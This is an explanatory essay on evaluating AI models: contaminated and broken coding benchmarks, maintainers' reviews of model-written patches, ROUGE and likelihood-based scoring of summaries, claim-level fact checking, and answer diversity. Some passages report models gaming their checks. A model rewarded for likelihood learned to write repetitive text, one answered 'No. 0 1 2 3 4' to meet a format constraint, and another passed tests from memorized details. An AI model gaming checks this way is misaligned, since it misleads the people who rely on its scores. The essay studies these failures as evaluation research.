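OpenAI's other reason was contamination: models had seen the problems and their solutions during training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce an original fix or details of a problem's wording from memory. Contamination makes narrow tests worse, because a model can pass them by reproducing a memorized detail it could not have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it.

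OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict and others too weak. Human reviewers judged that low test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, was the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while OpenAI's automated review put the figure at 4.1%. The top score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 points of that top score must have come from broken ones.

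*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the audit's results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then judge a score better, but it would still only measure whether code passes tests.

### Showing the passing code to a reviewer

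METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's opinion of the same code. METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues had taken the original developers 1.3 hours each on average. The model's changes passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the changes, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge.

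All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or type rules, and two had other quality problems, such as hard-to-read code. One passed the developers' tests even though it didn't implement the core function properly.

Four changes is a small sample. Even if half of all passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about one time in 16. The reviewers also weren't maintainers of these projects, and both projects have high standards that a small private program wouldn't need to meet.

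Unmergeable code could still save a developer time. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing change, about a third of the time it took to write one from scratch. "Mergeable" is another score of one or zero, so it leaves out partial value, as a strict answer key does.

For a larger follow-up, METR (2026) recruited four actual maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 changes written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The changes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the changes had passed its tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human developers' original changes, which the projects had merged before the benchmark was built from them. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from people.

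The maintainers would have merged only a third to a half of the models' changes that passed the tests. They accepted 68% of the changes written by humans. METR treats that figure as the best attainable result and divides the models' rates by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the passing changes, and the models' average score was 24 points lower when based on the maintainers' decisions than when based on the tests.

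The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't properly fix the issue or contained bugs, and some broke other code. Better tests could have caught these failures of correctness. Other changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which no test of the program's behaviour would reveal.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faults in their core function. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Anthropic models on quality, although it passed the tests about as often as the better ones.

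METR also estimated the task length, in the time a person would need, at which a model fails half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and eight minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. The exact numbers are uncertain because most SWE-bench problems fall within a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large gap between them reliable.

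### Human changes get rejected too

Maintainers turned down 32% of changes that their projects had once merged, so their judgments are evidently imprecise. Some of the rejections probably reflect personal taste, or standards that have risen since. METR's adjustment is meant to allow for this, but it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake. If they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones, a raw acceptance rate of 34% means that 41% of the changes were good. The adjustment gives 50%, which would overstate the models' performance.

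A second measure in the same study addresses this objection better. The maintainers rated how close each change was to being mergeable, and METR counted those rated above 80%. About 85% of the human changes passed this threshold, so the maintainers' taste affects this measure much less. The models still scored only about half as high on it as they did on the tests.

Another objection is that the models had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers submit a change, get feedback and revise it, and the human changes in the study had already been through that process. METR accepts this and says it isn't claiming that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems.

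Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, studied agents' pull requests on GitHub and found that successful ones involved rounds of review in which the agent moved towards what the reviewers wanted. This supports the objection, although pull requests that started out better may also have succeeded more easily. A user willing to review the code twice may find a model considerably more useful than METR's figures suggest, but neither a pass rate nor a merge rate includes the time the user spends reviewing.

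The tests could also have been unfair to the models, because METR counted every change that failed them as one that a maintainer would reject. To check, METR had maintainers review 31 failing changes, and they found that the tests had wrongly rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, but METR didn't choose the sample at random, and it is so small that one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

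### Which qualities a further test can check

Some of the maintainers' complaints could become automatic checks. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried to convert as many as possible for a benchmark called FrontierCode. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each, and set out what a change would need before they would merge it. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how they check each quality:

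| Quality | Check |
|---|---|
| The change does what the issue asks | Run hidden tests, which a model may adapt to different names or wording |
| It breaks nothing else and meets the build and style rules | Run the project's own tools |
| It includes meaningful tests | Run those tests on the old code, where they must fail |
| It touches only what it needs to | Limit the files and number of lines, sometimes with a judge model |
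| It is readable and follows the project's conventions | Have a judge model apply the maintainer's criteria |

Adapting the tests directly fixes the problem of narrow tests, since a solution that names its function something other than `get_annotation` could still pass. The check on the model's own tests is clever and takes little effort, but a test can easily satisfy it by accident, because any test that calls a newly added function will fail on the old code, whatever else it checks.

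The last row depends on a reader's judgement. In one task, the model had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings that ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would give the same result for both versions. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output. The maintainer made fixing this a condition for merging.

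Once the maintainer had pointed this out, a simple search for direct printing could probably have caught most cases, but someone first had to judge that it mattered. Similarly, a line limit on scope is easy to enforce, but somebody who knows the project has to choose it. Other qualities are harder to reduce to a rule, such as METR's example of documentation, where a program can check that it exists but not easily whether it explains anything. A judge model can automate the reading, but that still requires judgement, and its judgement may differ from the maintainer's.

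That judgement matters a lot when a test checks for something the task description doesn't mention. OpenAI treats such a test as defective, while Cognition deliberately includes unstated requirements that a good developer would infer. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) requires the model to fix both. The two positions are compatible if a requirement counts as fair whenever a careful reader of the code could work it out, which is roughly the standard OpenAI used in its second audit. People will still disagree about particular cases. In that audit, OpenAI's human reviewers found 249 broken tasks, while its automated pipeline had found 200.

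### How the latest models do

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's comparison with models newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so any later change in the gap between passing tests and being merged is unmeasured. The gap showed no clear sign of closing over the period the study covered. The models' adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test score, but METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR looked only at models that had led the field on release.

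FrontierCode is the nearest substitute. It gives each change a weighted score for the criteria it meets, or zero if the change fails any condition for merging. Cognition averages these scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* points out that this average is a different measure from the share of changes that pass. That share is at least as high as the average, because failing changes score zero and passing changes score at most 100%.

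In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led version 2.0 with 45.5%, so at least that share of its changes met every condition the maintainers had set. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Grok 4.7 scored 28.6%. On version 1.1, the same three models scored 54.6%, 53.3% and 47.6%. Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more conditions for merging, and the weaker models' scores fell the most.

Scores on the older versions of the benchmark rose quickly. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the 100 hardest tasks of the original version with 34.3%. Opus 5.5 later scored 54.6%, but Cognition had revised the benchmark by then, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Neither figure shows how many of the rejected changes worked. For readers to know that, Cognition would have to publish how often each model passed the behavioural tests alone, alongside how often it met all the conditions.

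## Why does a summary have no single correct answer?

Suppose a model writes a 100-token summary of a news article and gives every token a probability of 0.5. The probability of the whole summary is 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A computer sampling a billion summaries a second would take about 40 trillion years, on average, to produce the same one again.

A good summary can have a tiny probability. If a model has two equally good tokens to choose from at each of 100 positions, and gives each token a probability of 0.5, it can write 2¹⁰⁰ different summaries. All of them are good, but each has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Another model might write the same bad summary on every run, and that summary would have a probability of 1.

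Good summaries of the same article can differ in content as well as wording. If the article reports that a town council rejected a plan for a new bridge, one summary might open with the vote and another with the flood risk that led to it, and each might leave out details that the other includes. Nobody can list all the good summaries in advance, or all the correct programs for a coding problem, but a set of tests can identify most of the correct programs.

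### What is missing is a test

Sampling avoids the problem of tiny probabilities, as it does for short free-text answers. The share of sampled summaries that a checker accepts estimates the model's chance of writing an acceptable one. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) gives this chance as the quantity that training with a checker tries to maximise. If an editor read 60 sampled summaries of the bridge article and accepted 42, the estimate would be 0.70, with a standard error of 0.06.

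The estimate depends on the editor's rule. If the editor also required every summary to mention the cost of the bridge, perhaps only 24 of the same 60 would pass, and the estimate would fall to 0.40 even though the model hadn't changed. MMLU's answer key fixes the rule before anyone sees an answer, but somebody has to invent the rule for a summary, and another reader might want a different one.

A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor fit for summaries. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a response can meet some of the user's requirements and miss others, which makes "binary correctness too coarse". Researchers have mostly looked for scores that don't require deciding whether a summary is acceptable, and the oldest of these compare the summary with one that a person wrote.

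### Counting shared words

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference summary is "The council rejected the plan for a new bridge." A model that writes the false summary "The council approved the plan for a new bridge" matches eight of the nine words and six of the eight pairs of adjacent words, so it scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1 and 0.75 on ROUGE-2. A model that writes the accurate summary "Councillors voted against building another crossing" scores 0 on both because it shares no words with the reference.

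Over many summaries, such accidents might average out. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, tested whether they do. Three experts rated summaries of 100 news articles by 16 systems, on a scale from 1 to 5, for four qualities:

- coherence, or whether the sentences build into a well-organised whole;
- consistency, or whether the source supports every statement;
- fluency, or whether each sentence is well written;
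- relevance, or whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

The researchers then compared how ROUGE and the experts ranked the systems, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.53 with consistency, 0.52 with fluency, 0.41 with relevance and 0.25 with coherence. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.25 means ROUGE-1 put about five in eight pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, compared with four in eight for guessing. ROUGE-L had a tau of only 0.07 with coherence.

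The ratings of individual systems make the problem plainer.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own reference | 1 (against itself) | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| The article's first three sentences | 0.399 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| BanditSum, which copies selected sentences | 0.414 | 3.28 | 4.99 | 4.83 | 3.81 |
| Bottom-Up, which writes new sentences | 0.412 | 2.73 | 4.25 | 4.42 | 3.38 |

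Bottom-Up scored higher than the first three sentences on ROUGE-1 but lower on all four qualities. The references also scored lower than the first three sentences on all four, even though a summary identical to its reference gets a perfect ROUGE score. The dataset's compilers had made many of the references by joining the bullet points that a news site printed with its articles, and one ends with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news.

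ROUGE is even less useful for judging a single summary. In *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023), its correlations with the SummEval ratings of individual summaries ranged from about 0.10 to 0.26. Adding references written by a language model raised ROUGE-2's correlation with relevance from 0.19 to 0.28, but left ROUGE-1's almost unchanged. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) also found weak correlations with human ratings when it tested ROUGE with one, five and ten references. Even ten references cover very few of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible wordings.

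In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a summariser to write what people prefer instead of to match a reference. They showed people pairs of summaries, recorded which one each person preferred, and trained a model to predict those preferences. They then trained the summariser to write summaries that this model scored highly. When both summaries came from a model that had only learned to imitate references, the one people preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For pairs from the models trained on preferences, this fell to about 50%, no better than chance. ROUGE was therefore least informative about the models people would most want to compare. On news articles, readers also preferred the article's first three sentences to the reference summary, as the SummEval experts later did.

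*SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) still uses ROUGE to train models to summarise meetings and write poetry. Its reward is 60% word overlap with a reference and 40% ROUGE-L. This reward would give the false sentence about the bridge a score above 0.8 and the true paraphrase a score of 0.

### How probable is the reference?

An evaluator can also measure how probable the model finds the reference. This takes one pass through the model, which gives the probability of each reference token after the ones before it. The product of these probabilities shrinks as the text gets longer, so researchers usually take its logarithm and divide by the number of tokens N:

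average log probability = (1/N) × log P(reference | q).

Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative of the average log probability per token. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

A 20-token reference whose tokens each have probability 0.5 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁶. A 100-token reference whose tokens each have probability 0.6 has a total probability of only about 7 × 10⁻²³, even though the model predicts it better per token, with a perplexity of 1.67 compared with 2 for the shorter one.

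Normalising by length makes the numbers comparable, but they are no longer the probability of writing any particular answer, let alone an acceptable one. Averaging also hides errors where one wrong word changes the meaning. Suppose a model gave the word "rejected" in the 100-token reference a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.6, because it had wrongly interpreted the article as saying that the council approved the bridge. The perplexity would rise only from 1.67 to 1.74. A model that gets the whole story wrong could still score better than one that gets it right but would phrase it slightly differently.

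Stiennon and colleagues also tested log probability as a predictor of people's preferences. On summaries from their preference-trained models, it matched those preferences 50% of the time or less.

### Rewarding a model for predicting the reference

Since 2025, researchers have also used reference likelihood in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for mathematics and code is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, which requires a checker. Several groups have tried to replace the checker with the model's own probabilities.

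Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a method called VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. The model writes its reasoning, the program replaces the model's answer with the reference answer, and the reward is the probability the model gives the reference answer after that reasoning. If only one string counts as correct, this reward equals the model's chance of answering correctly after that reasoning, and its average over the model's possible reasoning is the correct-answer probability that Wolf and colleagues call helpfulness. The reward is also less noisy than a mark of 1 or 0 because it doesn't depend on which answer the model samples.

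VeriFree raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate checker model. But Zhou and colleagues trained it only on questions with answers of fewer than seven tokens, and there are few other ways to phrase a correct answer that short.

*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In its example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.006 and 0.032, a fivefold difference caused by one unlikely token, which might be an unusual synonym. The averages are 0.54 and 0.55. The method also subtracts the reference's score without reasoning, so that a model gets no reward for an answer that was already likely.

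RLPR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on seven benchmarks from 40.9% to 53.6%. Training with a rule-based checker reached 52.6%, and VeriFree reached 49.4% in RLPR's own run of it. These results show that a model can learn to reason without a checker in training, but all seven benchmarks have answers that can be marked right or wrong, and none includes a task like summarization.

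Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, did test longer answers. They trained small models on competition mathematics (MATH), where answers are short, and on mathematical proofs and Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers. These are the results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy on MATH | Average log probability of Alpaca references |
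|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | −1.35 |
| Reward is the reference's probability | 44.2% | −1.58 |
| Reward is the reference's log probability | 43.3% | −0.94 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on references, without reasoning | 14.4% | −0.94 |

On short answers, rewarding the probability and rewarding the log probability worked about equally well. On Alpaca, training on the plain probability made the model predict the references worse than before, because the probability of a long reference is so small, as calculated at the start of this section. If some reasoning doubles the probability of a 100-token reference from 8 × 10⁻³¹ to 16 × 10⁻³¹, the reward rises by only 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is far too little to learn from. The log probability rises by 0.69 with any doubling, however small the probability is.

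Log probability did no better on Alpaca than ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the references. The model also almost stopped reasoning, as its average reasoning length fell from 134 tokens to 14. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same collapse on proofs and cannot fully explain it.

Their results for long answers measure only how well the models predict the references. A model could improve on this measure without writing better answers, or write better answers that differ from the references. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the reference's log probability as a reward, to get more detail than a right-or-wrong grade provides, but it inserts the reference into a slot marked for the final answer. A summary has no such slot, because the whole text is the answer.

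### Probable text and good text

The methods above score text that somebody else wrote. When a model is rewarded for the likelihood of its own output, its answers can become more probable but worse. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for writing text to which it assigned a high probability given the request. The average log probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means a typical token's probability went from about 0.22 to 0.51. Over the same training, a judge model's rating of the answers, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to write long, repetitive text, which scores well because a phrase that has already appeared several times is easy to predict.

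Yoon and colleagues got better results by giving a bonus to answers whose likelihood fell between two levels measured before training, and no reward at all to answers above the upper level. This kept the average rating close to its original value, 4.59 compared with 4.51, while the models became better at following formatting instructions.

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, argue that training on human preferences sets likelihood and quality against each other. Let p(y) be the probability of a text y before this training, and let r(y) be the score from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like the text. In theory, the trained model has the distribution

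p₊(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where β controls how far training may move the model and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

In a large sample of texts from the trained model, the average of log p₊(y) settles near a fixed value, so the sum of the averages of log p(y) and r(y)/β must also settle near a fixed value. Tan and colleagues conclude that a sample with a higher average reward has a lower average likelihood under the original model.

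They checked this on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts and 25 sampling settings that differed in temperature and in how they excluded unlikely tokens. Average reward and average log probability had a correlation of −0.93 across large samples of texts, but the correlation for single texts was 0.38. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are grouped.

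The theorem doesn't fully explain the reversal. In large samples from a single setting, the average reward and the average log probability each converge, so their sum would be stable even without a trade-off. Averages of independent samples from one setting would also have the same correlation as single texts. The correlation of −0.93 must therefore come mainly from differences between the settings, and the paper reports that higher temperatures produced less probable texts with higher rewards.

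Despite this objection, likelihood can still give the wrong order when somebody compares answers produced at different settings, though it might help them choose between two answers that a model produced at the same setting. The size of the effect is less certain because the log probabilities are totals for whole texts. Longer texts have lower totals, so a reward model that gave long answers higher scores would produce some of the same trade-off.

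### Checking one claim at a time

A summary has no answer key, but the statements in it do. "The council rejected the plan" is either supported by the article or not. An evaluator can therefore split the summary into separate claims, compare each one with the source and compute

support = supported claims / all claims in the summary.

If a summary of the bridge article makes five claims and the article backs four of them, its support is 0.8. Whether the article backs a claim is a question with a right answer, so correctness can be judged claim by claim. Support measures consistency, one of SummEval's four qualities.

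A useless summary can easily get a perfect score for support. For example, a summary that only copies the sentence "The meeting began at seven o'clock" makes one claim, which the article supports, so its support is 1. In the SummEval ratings, systems that copied sentences scored between 4.97 and 4.99 for consistency, but two of them scored only about 3.2 or 3.3 for coherence. The experts also gave a summary about a palace guard's fall full marks for consistency but 1.7 for fluency, because it included the words "caught on camera camera camera".

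A summary's consistency also only weakly predicts its other qualities. *WIDAR* (2022) calculated Kendall's tau between human ratings of different qualities and found 0.25 for consistency and coherence, 0.27 for consistency and relevance, and 0.53 for coherence and relevance.

The same thing happens whenever an evaluator scores only the part of an answer that a program can check. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request and required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Judge models rated this reply 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the requirement.

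An obvious repair is to add a second measure for what the summary leaves out:

coverage = key facts in the summary / all key facts on a list.

The sentence about seven o'clock would have a coverage of 0. But somebody has to write the list of key facts. The article supports the result of the vote, the cost of the bridge, the engineers' warning and the time of the meeting equally well, so which of them are key depends on why someone is reading. Stiennon and colleagues had people score coverage and accuracy separately, but coverage still depended on the reader's judgement.

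### What recent summaries get wrong

Even widely used systems still have trouble with the part that evaluators can check. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis of AI Overviews, Google's generated search answers. About one claim in nine lacked support in its cited sources. If errors were independent, an answer with ten claims would have only a 31% chance of being fully supported. Errors probably cluster in particular answers, which would make fully supported answers more common. An unsupported claim may still be true, but readers can't confirm it by following the link.

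News organisations have assessed more than whether sources support an answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, the broadcasters' journalists judged more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Answering these questions is similar to summarising a single article, since the assistant has to condense what news reports say.

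The EBU (2025) reported significant problems in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a serious problem in 31%, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions, and accuracy was a major problem in 20%. About 25% of all answers therefore had a significant problem but no major inaccuracy. A check for major factual errors alone would have passed these answers, which make up more than half of those with significant problems.

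Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. The assistants also showed signs of progress. In a BBC study in February 2025, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant issues, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The figure was 37% in the BBC's part of the EBU study. All four products have changed since then, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants.

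The journalists' criteria are more durable. Besides accuracy, they wanted an answer to cite its sources, separate opinion from fact and give the context needed to understand the news. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes a follow-up guide that starts from the question of what makes a good response to a news question. Checking an answer claim by claim would catch some false attributions but not missing context. However, the journalists' criteria are professional standards, and the broadcasters have a direct interest in getting credit for their reporting. Ordinary readers might care less about sources and more about brevity.

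Omission can matter more than any of this. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno with two almost identical animated clips in which a car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The researchers asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. A summary could describe the car, the junction and the pedestrian accurately and receive a perfect score for support, yet omit the only important event. When a summary got a detail wrong, people who had watched the clip tended to remember that detail as the summary described it.

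The collision is an unusually easy case, because anyone's list of key facts would include it. The clips were also videos, so the systems may have failed to recognise the collision rather than recognised it and left it out. Either way, checking only the claims the summaries made would have missed the omission.

Sometimes it is unclear whether the source supports a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee checked about 4,900 summaries of scientific texts for conclusions broader than the original's. For example, a summary might turn "The drug reduced pain in the patients we studied" into "The drug reduces pain". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of containing a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for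 summaries by human experts.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy as when it asked for a simple summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the study appeared in April 2025, and the trend may not have continued in models released since.

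A strict checker would reject "The drug reduces pain" because the study covered only certain patients, while a lenient one would accept it as the study's finding. Scientists write such sentences themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret statements like "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. So a sentence that a scientist considers well supported can mislead a patient who takes it to apply to everyone.

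Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, replies to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on its purpose. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know that a trial included only adults under 60, but a researcher deciding which of 200 papers to read may be better off with a shorter sentence that omits the age limit.

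## What if people want different answers?

A doctor and a researcher can want different summaries of the same trial without either being wrong. For many requests, people want different things from an answer, or they want several answers to choose from. A single answer key doesn't account for either case.

### How much of real use has a correct answer?

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify the topic of one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025. The table shows five of their seven topics. The researchers didn't record whether a message had a correct answer, so the last two columns are an interpretation of their categories.

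| Topic | Share in mid-2025 | What a key or test could settle | What it couldn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | Whether a lesson's facts are right | Which training plan suits this person |
| Writing | 24% | Whether a translation keeps the meaning | Whether an email strikes the right tone |
| Seeking information | 24% | The qualifying time for a race | Which of two products to buy |
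| Multimedia | 7% | What an uploaded image shows | How a new picture should look |
| Technical help | 5% | The result of a calculation | Whether code is pleasant to read |

About 29% of messages seek information or technical help, the two categories that come closest to having answers that can be marked right or wrong. Chatterji and colleagues describe seeking information as covering factual information that should be the same for all users, and practical guidance as highly customised. The 29% could overstate the share of messages with correct answers, because seeking information includes recipes and shopping. It could also understate that share, because about 10% of all messages ask for tutoring or teaching, which counts as practical guidance even though an algebra lesson can be wrong.

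Even some information-seeking questions have no fixed answer. *WildSEEK* (2026) separates factoid queries, which an authoritative source can settle, from analytical queries, which include comparisons, predictions and questions of the form "Should I do X?"

Researchers most often measure correct answers on tasks such as programming and mathematical calculation, which make up only 4.2% and 3% of ChatGPT messages. Programmers may work elsewhere, through coding agents or on Claude, where coding makes up a much larger share of use. But the mismatch also exists for ordinary questions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks emphasise looking up facts, while users want structured explanations and knowledge they can apply.

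The broad pattern has lasted. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), guidance, writing and information-seeking still led in the second quarter of 2026, and multimedia had reached 7.8%. In its Economic Index report for June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified Claude conversations by what they produced. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and technical work made up about a sixth, excluding Claude Code, a separate coding product.

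Anthropic also rated how much each kind of output left to the model's judgement. Calculations, translations and question-answering left the least, and apps, games and presentations left the most. This rating is close to a measure of how far a request determines its answer, but not quite a measure of whether anyone can check the result. A translator still chooses among many good sentences, and an app that leaves hundreds of choices open can still be tested for crashes.

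Two research groups tried to count open-ended requests directly in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and got nearly opposite results. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) classified 26,070 short English queries as open-ended and 8,817 as closed, so about three quarters were open-ended. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) report that the vast majority of WildChat prompts do not allow several valid answers.

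Their criteria explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues excluded requests to write code or rewrite a given text. Jiang and colleagues kept only queries of 15 to 200 characters, which probably removed most requests that included a long text. They also counted explanations of concepts as open-ended. An explanation of inflation can take many forms, but the claims in it can be false, so its classification depends on whether one looks at the whole answer or at the individual claims.

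### Five draws, one idea

Suppose someone asks for a name for their grey filly, and five names would please them equally. Model A always answers "Silver Mist", which is one of the five. Model B picks each of the five with equal probability. Every answer from either model is acceptable, so both score 1.

If the owner asks five times, model A gives one idea. With model B, any particular name has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of never coming up. The owner therefore sees 5 × (1 − 0.33) = 3.4 different names on average. In general, if the model gives idea i with probability pᵢ, then

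expected number of distinct ideas in k draws = Σ (1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k).

The correct-answer probability is the same for both models because it is an average over single draws. Pass@5 is also the same, since both models are certain to produce at least one acceptable name. The definition can even give the less useful model a higher score. Suppose model C gives each of the five names with probability 0.18 and something useless the other 10% of the time. It scores 0.9, lower than model A, but it gives 3.1 different acceptable names on average in five draws, and an owner looking for ideas would much rather have it than model A.

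The owner could instead ask for five names in one reply, and a grader could treat the list as the answer and count the names. That solves the problem for one owner, but a thousand owners who each ask once for a name would still all get "Silver Mist". Each might be content, and the average score would again be 1. Whether the repetition matters depends on the request. People rarely mind sharing a good recipe, but a company's motto is worth less if its competitors have the same one.

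### Counting the ideas

*NoveltyBench* applies this kind of count to real models. Zhang and colleagues wrote 100 prompts that should have many good answers, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took another 1,000 from WildChat. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of 20 models at temperature 1, then grouped the answers. Two answers counted as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot but new character names did not count as different.

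A trained classifier did the grouping. It agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the main text, and on 71% according to an appendix, so the counts are rough.

The researchers also calculated a utility score that combines variety with quality. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability p, which they set to 0.8. An answer that repeats an earlier idea earns nothing, and a new idea earns its quality rating uᵢ, from 1 to 10:

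utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × uᵢ, summed over the answers that bring a new idea.

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would have a utility of 2.24 out of 10. Some of the models hardly did better:

| Model | Distinct ideas in ten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
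| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Small models gave the most varied answers, and larger models in the same family often gave less varied ones. But Llama 3.2 1B, which had the most ideas, had a lower utility than GPT-4o because many of its ideas were poor. All of these models are now old.

For comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked to name the filly, they gave eight different names, including Oolong and Greg. GPT-4o answered five times, suggesting Silver Mist three times, Luna Cascade once and Luna Mist once. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, the eight people named eight cars, while GPT-4o named the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid every time.

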